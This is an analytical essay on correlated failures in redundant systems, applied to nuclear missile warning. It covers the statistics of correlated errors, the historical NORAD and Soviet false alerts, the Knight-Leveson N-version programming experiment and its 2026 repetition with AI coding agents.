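The bleak part of Eckhardt and Lee's result comes from their assumption that the same events are hard for everybody. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, relaxed it. They supposed that one team must use method A and the other method B, where the methods might differ in programming language or in how the team tests its work. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

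joint failure rate = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The mathematical case for dual phenomenology is that joint false alarms are rarer when different events cause false alarms in each channel. Suppose that solar glare makes up 0.1% of harmless events and sets off the infrared channel 90% of the time. Dead satellites make up another 0.1% and set off the radar just as often. Otherwise, each channel gives a false alarm 0.01% of the time. Each channel's average false alarm rate is still about 0.001, but both give a false alarm on only about 0.2 events in a million, a fifth of the rate under independence. When both channels give an alarm, the chance of an attack is 84%, compared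 with 0.1% when the same events caused false alarms in both.

Suppose the two channels share a small blind spot because their developers trained both classifiers on a data set that mislabelled one unusual kind of rocket test, and such tests make up one harmless event in 10,000. If each classifier mistakes them for an attack 90% of the time, the joint rate rises to about 81 in a million, and the probability of attack after two alarms falls from 84% to about 1%, even though the sensors are as different from each other as before. Each channel's own false-alarm rate has risen by less than a tenth, so someone who tested the channels one at a time might not be concerned.

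Littlewood and colleagues make the same distinction for safety systems in general. They write that using different physical principles makes the physical failures of sensors and transmission links less correlated, but does not guarantee that design faults in the processing are independent. They ask for positive evidence before anyone claims a low correlation.

Negative correlation is particularly hard to establish. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations using data from two experiments. The correlation was positive in John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment with separately written programs, and negative in an experiment in which researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived, and see no way at present to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application.

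Using a second method does not always reduce joint failures. If method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a program from each can fail together more often than two programs built with A. But two programs built with mediocre methods that have very different weaknesses can fail together less often than two built with the best method. Project managers seldom have the figures on each method's weaknesses that would show which case applies.

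### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often skip the question of why channels fail together and estimate only how often they do. Nuclear power led the way; Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidance on modelling such failures to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. A common shortcut is the *beta factor*, β, the probability that when one channel fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. For two channels with failure rate p,

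joint failure rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first part covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. When failures are rare, β is almost equal to r. With p = 0.001, a β of 0.01 gives 11 joint failures in a million, the same as an r of 0.01.

Littlewood reports that Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, writing about hardware in 1981, had some data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. Their example was a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail on as many as 18 demands in 1,000. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each could fail on only about five.

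Nobody knows whether false alarms in missile warning fall in that range. If they do, then under the earlier assumptions two agreeing alarms would imply a probability of attack between about 1.4% (β = 0.07) and 0.2% (β = 0.4). The correlation of 0.01 in the main example is well below the hardware range, so it is not a pessimistic choice.

The formula also implies that if a common cause disables every channel at once, the joint failure rate cannot drop below βp, however many channels there are. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.01, ten channels would all fail together about ten times in a million, only slightly less often than two channels would.

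### When better accuracy makes up for lost independence

A small correlation can cancel the benefit of making both channels much more accurate. This weakens the main reply to concerns about correlated errors, which is that AI could improve each channel so much that a little correlation would not matter. Under the formula, two independent channels that each give a false alarm once in 1,000 events have a joint false-alarm rate of one in a million. If both channels become ten times better, at p = 0.0001, but their correlation r rises from 0 to 0.01, the joint rate is 1.01 in a million, almost the same as before.

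The reply works much better for poor channels than for reliable ones. Two channels that share every error still fail together less often than two independent ones if their error rate is below the square of the independent channels' rate. Channels that err once in 20 events, as in the earlier example, would have to get below one in 400, which is plausible. Channels that already err only once in 1,000 would have to get below one in a million.

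But existing channels are not perfectly independent either. American infrared satellites share ground software, and one unit operates both satellites and radars. If r is already 0.01, the old joint rate is 11 in a million, and the same tenfold improvement in accuracy would lower it unless r rose above about 0.11. Comparing a new AI channel with an imaginary independent one, rather than with the correlated channels already in use, will therefore exaggerate the harm of the change.

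The effect of an improvement also depends on which errors it removes. Littlewood raises the possibility that common faults differ in kind from those of a single channel, so that work on the channels removes mostly single-channel faults and the common share grows. He found little hard evidence either way. A hypothetical case shows how severe the effect could be. Suppose that one harmless event in 10,000 sets off each channel 90% of the time, and every other event does so 0.09% of the time. Each channel's average error rate is about one in 1,000, and the joint rate is 82 in a million. Developers then eliminate every error on the ordinary events. Each channel's error rate falls by a factor of 11, but the joint rate falls only to 81 in a million. The correlation rises from about 0.08 to 0.9, even though the developers added no shared component.

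Average accuracy is the wrong target for a system that depends on agreement. If the developers had instead halved the error rate on the confusing events, they would have cut the joint error rate to about a quarter of its original value.

Fewer false alarms in a single channel would still be useful in a way the joint rate does not capture. Crews would have fewer detections to investigate and more time for each, and they might take the remaining ones more seriously.

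### Missed attacks, and whether to require both channels

The examples so far have assumed that a warning requires both channels to report an attack. This rule reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Acting on a report from either channel would miss fewer attacks, but every false alarm would get through. The table compares the two rules for channels that give false alarms on 0.1% of harmless events and miss 1% of attacks.

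| Rule | Error, per million harmless events or attacks | Independent | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both channels must report | False alarms | 1 | 11 |
| Both channels must report | Missed attacks | 19,900 | 19,801 |
| Either channel is enough | False alarms | 1,999 | 1,989 |
| Either channel is enough | Missed attacks | 100 | 199 |

Correlation between the channels' errors increases whichever kind of error the decision rule is meant to prevent. Shared false alarms are the danger when both channels must report, and shared misses are the danger when a report from either is enough. The other kind of error becomes very slightly rarer, because channels that err on the same events affect fewer events in total.

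The missed attacks in the table only double, while the false alarms rise elevenfold, because even independent channels would more often coincide by chance at a miss rate of 1%. Uneven difficulty is again much worse than a small correlation. Suppose that 1% of possible attacks use a missile that each channel overlooks 90% of the time, and that each channel misses 0.1% of the rest. Each channel still misses about 1% overall. Both miss about 0.8% of attacks, some 80 times the rate under independence, so the second channel gives almost no extra protection.

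That calculation treats the attacker's missile as a random draw, which is optimistic. Unlike a natural source of error such as solar glare, a government planning an attack could choose the missile or trajectory that it expected the other side's software to misjudge. The relevant figure would then be the joint miss rate for the chosen attack, which is 81% in this example, rather than an average over possible attacks.

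Requiring both channels also takes time. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguish *launch on warning*, in which one family of sensors provides enough evidence for a decision, from *launch under attack*, which requires both satellites and radar. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives the decision time that each posture would leave American leaders. For an attack by land-based missiles, the central values are about 20 minutes with one family of sensors and about 15 with both. For submarine-launched missiles, they are about three minutes and practically none, so leaders would have almost no time to make use of an independent second report.

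### Models of nuclear war by false alarm

A few researchers have tried to estimate the risk of a war that starts with a false warning. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, explains the general method, which breaks a catastrophe that has never happened into sequences of events that could lead to it. The method is used in nuclear power and spaceflight, and he warns of significant difficulties in applying it to nuclear deterrence. These difficulties affect, among other things, the treatment of dependence between warnings.

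Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's false-alarm data to study launch on warning. They concluded that a long crisis had roughly a 50% chance of producing a false alarm serious enough to set off a nuclear attack. Barrett and colleagues describe this figure as the probability of serious false alarms that remain unresolved in a crisis, when leaders might face great pressure to launch. They add that Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how likely a crisis was. In this kind of analysis, a single warning can be dangerous if nobody explains it in time. The 50% figure therefore depends mainly on how often such warnings occur and how long they last, and does not measure how often two sensors err together.

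Barrett and colleagues built a fuller model of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that would cause it. In their model, a false alarm during a calm period leads to war only if it reaches a threat assessment conference, officers promote it to a missile attack conference, and leaders decide to launch.

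A threat assessment conference usually follows detections by two kinds of sensor. Barrett and colleagues' model takes the rate of these conferences from American records for 1977 to 1983, which show either none or two a year, instead of multiplying the false-alarm rates of satellites and radars. Missile display conferences numbered between 43 and 255 a year, evidently excluding routine ones. Using the count of threat assessment conferences was sensible because it already reflects whatever caused channels to fail together in those years, so the model did not have to assume that sensors fail independently. But the count does not separate each channel's own errors from those the channels share, and it comes from equipment that the United States has largely replaced.

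Barrett and colleagues treat such events as a Poisson process, which in its basic form means that they occur at a constant average rate and that one event does not make another more likely. A lasting shared fault would break that assumption. A bad software update might cause several false alarms in a week, and commanders could take the later ones as confirmation of the first.

The rules change in a crisis. The *Appendix* cites the analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence in an attack. So if intelligence already pointed to war, one sensor would be enough. NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and in a crisis it was prepared to count the failure as a sign of attack.

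Bayes' rule can justify part of this. With the illustrative numbers above, one alarm multiplies the odds of attack by about 1,000. Intelligence that did the same would deserve equal weight, and the two together would raise the probability to about 50%. But this holds only if the intelligence and the alarm are separate evidence. A crew that has just heard that war is likely may accept a doubtful detection it would have rejected the day before. Its report then partly reflects the intelligence, so treating them as two separate sources counts some of the same information twice. Treating an outage as a sign of attack creates another risk of common-mode failure, because a fault in shared software could disable one sensor and cause a false detection in another.

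Barrett and colleagues partly account for the effects of a crisis. Their model uses separate launch probabilities for calm and crisis, and in a crisis it also counts a single-sensor warning still unresolved when the decision time runs out. They had no historical case from which to estimate the probability that leaders would launch in a crisis after a missile attack conference, so they gave every value from 0 to 1 equal weight. They also treated the probability of a crisis as an outside input, which leaves out the possibility that a false alarm might help cause one.

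To estimate how a shared AI model would change the risk, an analyst would have to replace the old conference rate with an error rate for each modern channel and a term for the errors the channels share. There are no public data for either.

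## What past false alerts show about independent checks

Records of past false alerts cannot supply the missing error rates, but they show how crews caught particular errors. For each alert, the important questions are how people knew the warning was false and whether the same fault could have corrupted their evidence too. The best records are American and cover October 1979 to June 1980. A Soviet false alarm in 1983 is just as famous, but the public account of it depends heavily on one officer's memory.

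### June 1980: stray digits in an outgoing message

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. NORAD assembled them with a *multiplexer*, a device that put the results of its analysis into message form. When a circuit in the multiplexer failed, 2s began to replace some of the zeros. According to Hart and Goldwater, both the fields that changed and the posts that received the false digits were random.

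The false alert first appeared on 28 May and lasted six seconds, too short for anyone to act on. It returned at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives how many missiles the displays showed.

| Time after the first false display | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon command centre | NORAD |
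|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, soon 200 | None | None |
| 6 minutes | 2,020 | None | None |
| 12 minutes | Not stated | 200, then 220 that had supposedly already landed | None |

In less than two minutes, Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Pentagon's duty officer later convened a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference itself caused Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off as a further precaution. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

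Officers had rejected the data long before that because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

The best of these clues was that the sensors showed no missiles, because satellite and Pave Paws data went directly to all four posts without passing through the multiplexer. According to the Department of Defense, duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. This check was incomplete, however, because the 2,020 missiles shown at Strategic Air Command appeared as a report from the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, whose radars sent their data only to NORAD. Officers at Strategic Air Command could see for themselves that the satellites had detected no launch, but they had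 to ask NORAD about those radars.

NORAD could give a reliable answer because its own screen received information by another route, so the false numbers never appeared there. This separation also made the fault harder to find, because NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

The other two clues depended on how this circuit failed. If it had put the same believable number into every message, the posts would have agreed with each other and the pattern might have looked reasonable.

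Even the sensor check came too late to prevent the first precautions. Brown wrote in *False Missile Alerts* (1980), another memorandum to Carter, that the right people recognised the error within two or three minutes. The bomber crews were already on their way by then, because Strategic Air Command raised their alert level at any sign of missiles, however unlikely.

After 3 June, engineers installed a software trap to catch the error if it recurred, and NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. The error recurred on 6 June, but the trap did not identify it immediately, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which is diversity in the strict sense. By July, Strategic Air Command was to wait for NORAD to report medium or high confidence, or for direct sensor data,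 before taking its first steps, according to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). NORAD also gained a display of its outgoing messages and changed their format so that a test message no longer looked like an attack warning with the numbers left at zero.

Investigators knew where the error had entered but were less sure of its exact cause. Hart and Goldwater list an engineering analysis that blamed a 46-cent chip, which is also the popular explanation, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) cites a July memorandum in which Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. A second problem, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), was insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. No program compared these messages with the main computer's reports, so NORAD could send out a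 message reporting 2,020 missiles when the main computer had reported none.

### November 1979: a realistic attack on several screens

Seven months earlier, on 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack had entered NORAD's live warning computers. The false picture appeared at NORAD, the Pentagon and the alternate command centre in Maryland. At least ten fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft took off, though the President was not on board.

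Brown admitted in his account for Carter that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way. Odom forwarded the account within the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Forden points out in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the 1979 test data formed a recognisable attack, whereas the displays in 1980 jumped between numbers that made no sense.

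Bayes' rule explains why the false picture in November was harder to reject than those in June. A real attack would be very unlikely to produce a missile count that jumped at random and differed from post to post, so the June displays were themselves evidence against an attack. The November simulation showed what its designers expected a real attack to look like, so nothing in the picture counted strongly against one, and officers had to look for contrary evidence elsewhere.

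Comparing posts could also be misleading. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the warning did not seem to be a local glitch because it appeared in several places. That was correct, but the posts agreed because they all displayed data from the same NORAD computers, so three matching screens provided no more evidence of an attack than one.

According to Brown, the direct sensor feeds allowed officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon to notice within a minute that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had no submarine-launched missiles to track. By his account, the final judgement came less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the data to NORAD's assessment. In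 November, officers identified the error from the lack of sensor detections alone, without the other clues that crews would have in June 1980.

Later accounts oversimplify the cause. Forden and Wright both write that someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because NORAD was using the software to test its computers and the test data somehow crossed into the regular warning display. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the failure and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it.

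The best-known story about these alerts may come from June 1980 rather than November 1979. Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at 3 a.m. about 250 Soviet missiles and then another about 2,200. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. Forden puts the start of the November alert shortly before 9 a.m., so the hour fits June better. The faulty circuit behind the June alert could also have produced the figure of 2,200 by writing 2s over zeros, although it could not have produced 250 that way.

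### Errors that arrived through the sensors' own channels

In both the November and June alerts, the fault was in equipment that handled data from the sensors, so checking the sensors directly could show that the alerts were false. This check is weaker when the error starts in a sensor or its ground station.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two such errors during tests in March 1980. On 5 March, the computer at a new Pave Paws site, not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real. The next day, somebody put a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. Two memoranda in the file differ on whether the operator in Australia made the mistake or received a wrong instruction from Buckley. An officer who checked the satellites' own channel on 6 March would have found the false data there.

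On 6 March, people caught the error because they knew about the test. Everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice, a general was monitoring, and the command posts were on a shared voice line. Their knowledge of the test did not depend on the faulty data, but this safeguard works only for planned tests.

A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon produced a less easily explained error on 3 October 1979. Odom reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three West Coast radars had indicated, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Two days after the event, he wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further investigation had made a falling object look less likely, and that the software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. A year later, Senators Hart and Goldwater attributed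 the warning to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. They may be right, since they wrote later, but they did not say what had settled the question.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 also began with a sensor. Forden explains that the Oko satellites looked across the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against black space, which was meant to reduce false alarms from clouds and snow. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the system reported several launches. It had entered service only the year before, and Forden thinks this may have been the first time the alignment had occurred.

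Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that monitored the satellites. In press interviews he said he had not reported the alarm up the chain of command because he thought nobody would begin a war with just five missiles. His check was a judgement about how an enemy would behave. The clouds that caused the false alarm could not affect his reasoning about the enemy, but his conclusion depended on how many false launches they produced. Forden suggests that a report of hundreds might have led to a Soviet launch. By the same reasoning, Petrov would also have dismissed a small real attack. In January 1995, Russian radar technicians thought a single research rocket from Norway resembled an American missile sent to blind their radars, so five missiles are not obviously too few to start a war.

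Ground radar could check a satellite warning by a different physical method, but probably not as early as Petrov needed. Forden mentions no radar report from that night. A ground-based radar cannot usually track a missile until it rises above the horizon, and a missile from the American interior would have had to fly for some time before Soviet radars could detect it. Before then, an empty radar screen would have given Petrov almost no evidence about whether an attack was under way. It would have become strong evidence against one only later in the flight. Forden says the Soviet Union apparently later launched satellites into a different orbit to get a second viewing angle. This would guard against the same reflection, but both sets of satellites would still depend on light.

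In the 1995 case, Russia could check the radar alarm against data from its satellites, which still covered the American missile fields continuously. Forden infers that President Yeltsin's display showed no massive attack.

### How often ambiguous detections reached a conference

These incidents occurred amid a large amount of routine checking. Command posts held 78 display conferences on possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, a rise from 6.5 to 11.5 a month. The rate of routine conferences nearly tripled, so neither rate is a steady baseline. The counts can still be used to help decide how long a test of joint errors should last.

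The number of false alarms depends heavily on the definition. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven since 1960, all of which NORAD's commander had assessed with "no" confidence. Two average months of 1979 had more possible-threat conferences than that.

Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences. GAO adds a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, puts that incident below this level. Two of the senators' four began with a sensor, one with the Mount Hebo report and the other with a real Soviet training launch on 15 March 1980. There were 147 conferences on possible threats, so roughly one in 70 went further because of something a sensor had detected. A far larger share of computer and communications faults reached the higher level,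 since they caused the other two threat assessment conferences even though NORAD officials guessed that such faults produced false information only two or three times a year.

A fault in shared equipment may therefore be more likely to get past the first filter, perhaps because it can show hundreds of missiles on a display at once. But this inference rests on only four events, the officials had kept no records of such faults before June 1980, and the 3 June conference was held partly to close the incident.

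None of these cases is known to have involved a satellite and a radar both reporting a missile that did not exist. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose that all 147 possible threats were false detections by one sensor, and that a sensor of the other kind correctly contradicted every one. If the second sensor had a 2% chance of sharing each error, there would still be about a one-in-20 chance of seeing no shared errors in 147 cases. With the error correlation of 0.01 used in the earlier example, the chance would be about one in five, and even that small a correlation greatly weakens the evidence from two alarms.

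The cases also provide no direct evidence about missed attacks, because no attacks occurred. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether crews who had handled the false data well could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one.

Every known false alert ended safely, and people responsible for the warning system wrote many of the surviving documents, some of which remain partly secret. Circumstances also helped. Wright says low tension between the superpowers made officers sceptical from the start in 1979. According to a National Security Archive summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a false alert could have ended worse during a crisis, or if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests. For example, several missiles were launched on 15 March, and Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call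 on Missile Warning* (1980) that the possible impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the multiplexer had failed that night, officers would have seen real sensor detections alongside the false numbers.

### The June 1980 fault with one model at every post

We can only infer what would have happened in June 1980 if every command post had used the same AI model to clean incoming data, classify it and draw the display. Nobody has tested such a system against this fault.

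The mismatch between the posts' displays would probably have been the easiest clue to lose. If one central copy of the model had supplied every display, all the posts would have shown the same picture. Separate copies would have received different garbled messages and might still have disagreed. But if they reported categories instead of raw numbers, one post's 200 missiles and another's 2,020 could both have appeared as "large attack". In 1985, GAO listed differences in how NORAD's and other commands' computers processed data as one of the remaining problems. Removing such differences can prevent needless confusion, but it also removes a chance to notice a fault.

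It is harder to predict how a model would have handled the illogical pattern. Officers could see the count jump from 2 to 200, and the Pentagon's display showed missiles landing that no sensor had tracked. Software that treated such jumps as noise might have discarded the false missiles, which would have been the best outcome. It might instead have smoothed the count into a steady number and shown a believable raid. The model would then have removed the signs that the data were wrong, and the officers would have seen something closer to the November 1979 picture.

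The best clue in 1980 that the alert was false was that the sensors had detected nothing. With an AI model in the warning system, officers could still have seen this if the raw satellite and radar readings had reached their displays without passing through the model. If the model had handled those readings too, officers would have had this clue only if the display was designed to include it. A display that showed only "attack probable" would not have told them whether any sensor had detected anything.

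The model could also have ended the alert in seconds. The false messages were crude and contradicted both the sensors and NORAD's main computer, so a model with access to all three could have flagged the contradiction before anyone started an engine. However, ordinary software can do this as well, and NORAD's own remedy was programs that checked each outgoing message against its source data. The trap that engineers had written for the same fault only three days earlier missed the repeat on 6 June, and a model trained on old faults could miss a new variant in the same way.

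The simulated attack of November 1979 would probably have been harder for the model than the stray digits. Developers would have had to train the model largely on simulated attacks, and the false data that morning came from a simulation. The model might have classified the data as an attack with high confidence and shown the same result at every post. Officers would then have needed the raw sensor feeds, or a call from someone who knew about the test, to find out the model was wrong.

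## Experiments on independently written software

NORAD's switch to a different kind of backup computer in June 1980 made sense only if programs written by different people tend to fail on different occasions. *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, depends on the same assumption. Several teams write the same program from the same requirements without talking to each other. The versions then run on the same input, and a vote decides which answer the system uses. If only one of three versions makes an error, the other two outvote it.

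Software redundancy copies a method from hardware, where engineers run several identical circuits and outvote the one that breaks. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, note that hardware redundancy works well because parts wear out independently, and that this does not necessarily hold for software. A design mistake is in the program from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it.

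The early case for the method nevertheless rested on independent failures. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, a majority fails on only about three inputs in a million. The method's "fundamental conjecture", as Avizienis called it, was that separate programming efforts would make similar errors unlikely. Some supporters also expected savings, since a vote might make up for less thorough testing, and one suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

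### Twenty-seven programs for one missile-defence decision

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the conjecture on a problem from an aerospace company. The Launch Interceptor program reads up to 100 points that represent radar echoes and determines whether they come from a threat. It checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results by rules that vary from case to case and determines whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor.

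Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. They worked from the same requirements and 15 worked examples, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set would have filtered out shared mistakes.

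Knight and Leveson ran the accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted 28th program from an earlier project. Each program had to produce 241 true-or-false results per input, one of which was the launch decision. Any wrong result counted as a failure, so the failure rates below are not rates of wrong launch decisions. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and they estimated that a million such events corresponded to about 20 years of use.

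Their hypothesis was that each version fails with its own fixed probability on every input, regardless of what the others do. The failure rates of the 27 versions then give the probability P that more than one fails on the same input:

P = 1 − P(no version fails) − P(exactly one version fails)

If K is the number of inputs on which two or more versions actually failed, and n is the number of tests, the statistic

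z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

measures how many standard deviations K lies above its expected value. Under independence, z would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, and their test of independence gave z = 100.51.

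Joint failures of three or more versions departed even further from what chance would produce. At least three versions failed together on 704 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, three or more would probably not have failed together on any of the million inputs.

The figures for pairs are the most useful here because a warning system usually compares two channels. Averaged over all 351 pairs, the counts imply that two versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.4 if their failures had been independent. That corresponds to an error correlation r of roughly 0.018. The value of 0.01 in the earlier worked examples is therefore close to the correlation between programs that people wrote separately and without shared software.

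Pairs of programs varied widely around the average. Many pairs never failed together, but one Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would have been expected to share less than one failure. Their correlation was about 0.59.

The test cannot show why the failures coincided. It assumes that every input is equally hard for a given version, so it would reject independence even if the programmers had nothing in common and some inputs were harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Knight and Leveson had to examine the faults themselves to find the cause.

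### Why separate programmers failed on the same inputs

They found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The faults unique to one program included ordinary slips, such as typing *i* for *j*, while the shared ones were generally subtler.

For example, one task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can treat one point as a corner and measure the angle between the lines to the other two. If the points are on a straight line, the angle is 180 degrees when the corner lies between the others and zero when it lies at one end. More than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The numbers differed because the surrounding code was different, but every input that caused the second program to fail also caused the first to fail.

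Another mistake was to compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Four programmers made this mistake, and it caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs. But there were only eight inputs on which it made more than one program fail. Two channels can therefore contain the same fault and still rarely fail together.

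Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. An auditor who searched two programs for identical mistakes would miss these faults.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes one way that unrelated mistakes can make versions fail together. If a program reports "true" when any of several conditions holds, a mistake in calculating one condition can change the output only when all the others are false. Every version receives the same input, so unrelated mistakes in different versions become visible at the same time. Bishop calculates that this could raise joint failures in the Launch Interceptor problem to ten or a hundred times the rate expected under independence, and suggests that the problem may be close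 to a worst case. The effect Knight and Leveson found may therefore be unusually large. But Bishop also reports that shared failures limited the benefit of voting in later experiments on flight control and navigation, where there was little scope for mistakes to be hidden in this way.

### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA objected that the experiment had not followed proper N-version methods. They criticised the casual programming process, the small size of the programming task and the acceptance test of only 200 cases. Their own experiments, run under stricter rules, had produced very few identical faults.

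Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Their average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the UCLA test cases may have been harder. The UCLA researchers had also counted identical faults rather than joint failures, and had not tested for independence. One UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the teams had little room to write different programs.

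Professional experience did not seem to protect against shared errors. Failures in the program written by an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience correlated with failures in the program written by a Virginia student with no such experience.

The reply is convincing on the question of independence. Eckhardt and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a NASA-sponsored follow-up with 20 programs from four universities. Knight was a co-author, but so was John Kelly, one of the critics.

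But the critics were right that better methods help. In a later flight-control experiment that Bishop describes, teams followed strict rules for communicating and tested far more thoroughly. After the second round of acceptance tests, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that nobody should calculate a system's reliability by assuming that its versions fail independently, not that the technique was useless.

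### Several ordinary versions or one good version

Several versions can be worth having even if they often fail together. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* that a vote among versions of ordinary quality would be more reliable than one excellent version, and more cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that in the Knight-Leveson experiment, a single version failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million, while a vote among three versions failed on about 37. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 19, which is a worthwhile improvement, but the individual failure rates imply a factor of more than 600 if the versions had failed independently.

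Hatton also thought that the advantage would grow as versions became more reliable, but in the NASA data it tended to shrink. Littlewood and colleagues looked at six simulated operating conditions, some with failed sensors. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 64 where single versions failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only by a factor of about two where they failed on 0.004%. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the advantage could either grow or shrink as reliability improves. Still, a second program may add much less to a mature warning system than to a mediocre one.

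Hatton's argument also depends on what the system does when its versions disagree. With only two versions, there is no majority. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that stopped trains by turning the signals red when its two programs disagreed, and an Airbus flap control that disconnected itself. A missile warning system has no equally safe option, because any response risks either a false alarm or a missed attack.

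### The same question with AI programmers

Writing several versions of a program was expensive, which limited the technique to a few safety-critical uses. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code, can now write extra versions cheaply. Two studies in 2026 tested whether programs written by different models fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with the original requirements. A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it write, run and correct a program by itself. The experiment used five agent systems and 23 models. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200-case acceptance test.

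| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one version, per million inputs | About 700 | 387 |
| Inputs with joint failures, expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs with joint failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| z | 100.5 | 29.2 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote, per million inputs | 37 | 131 |

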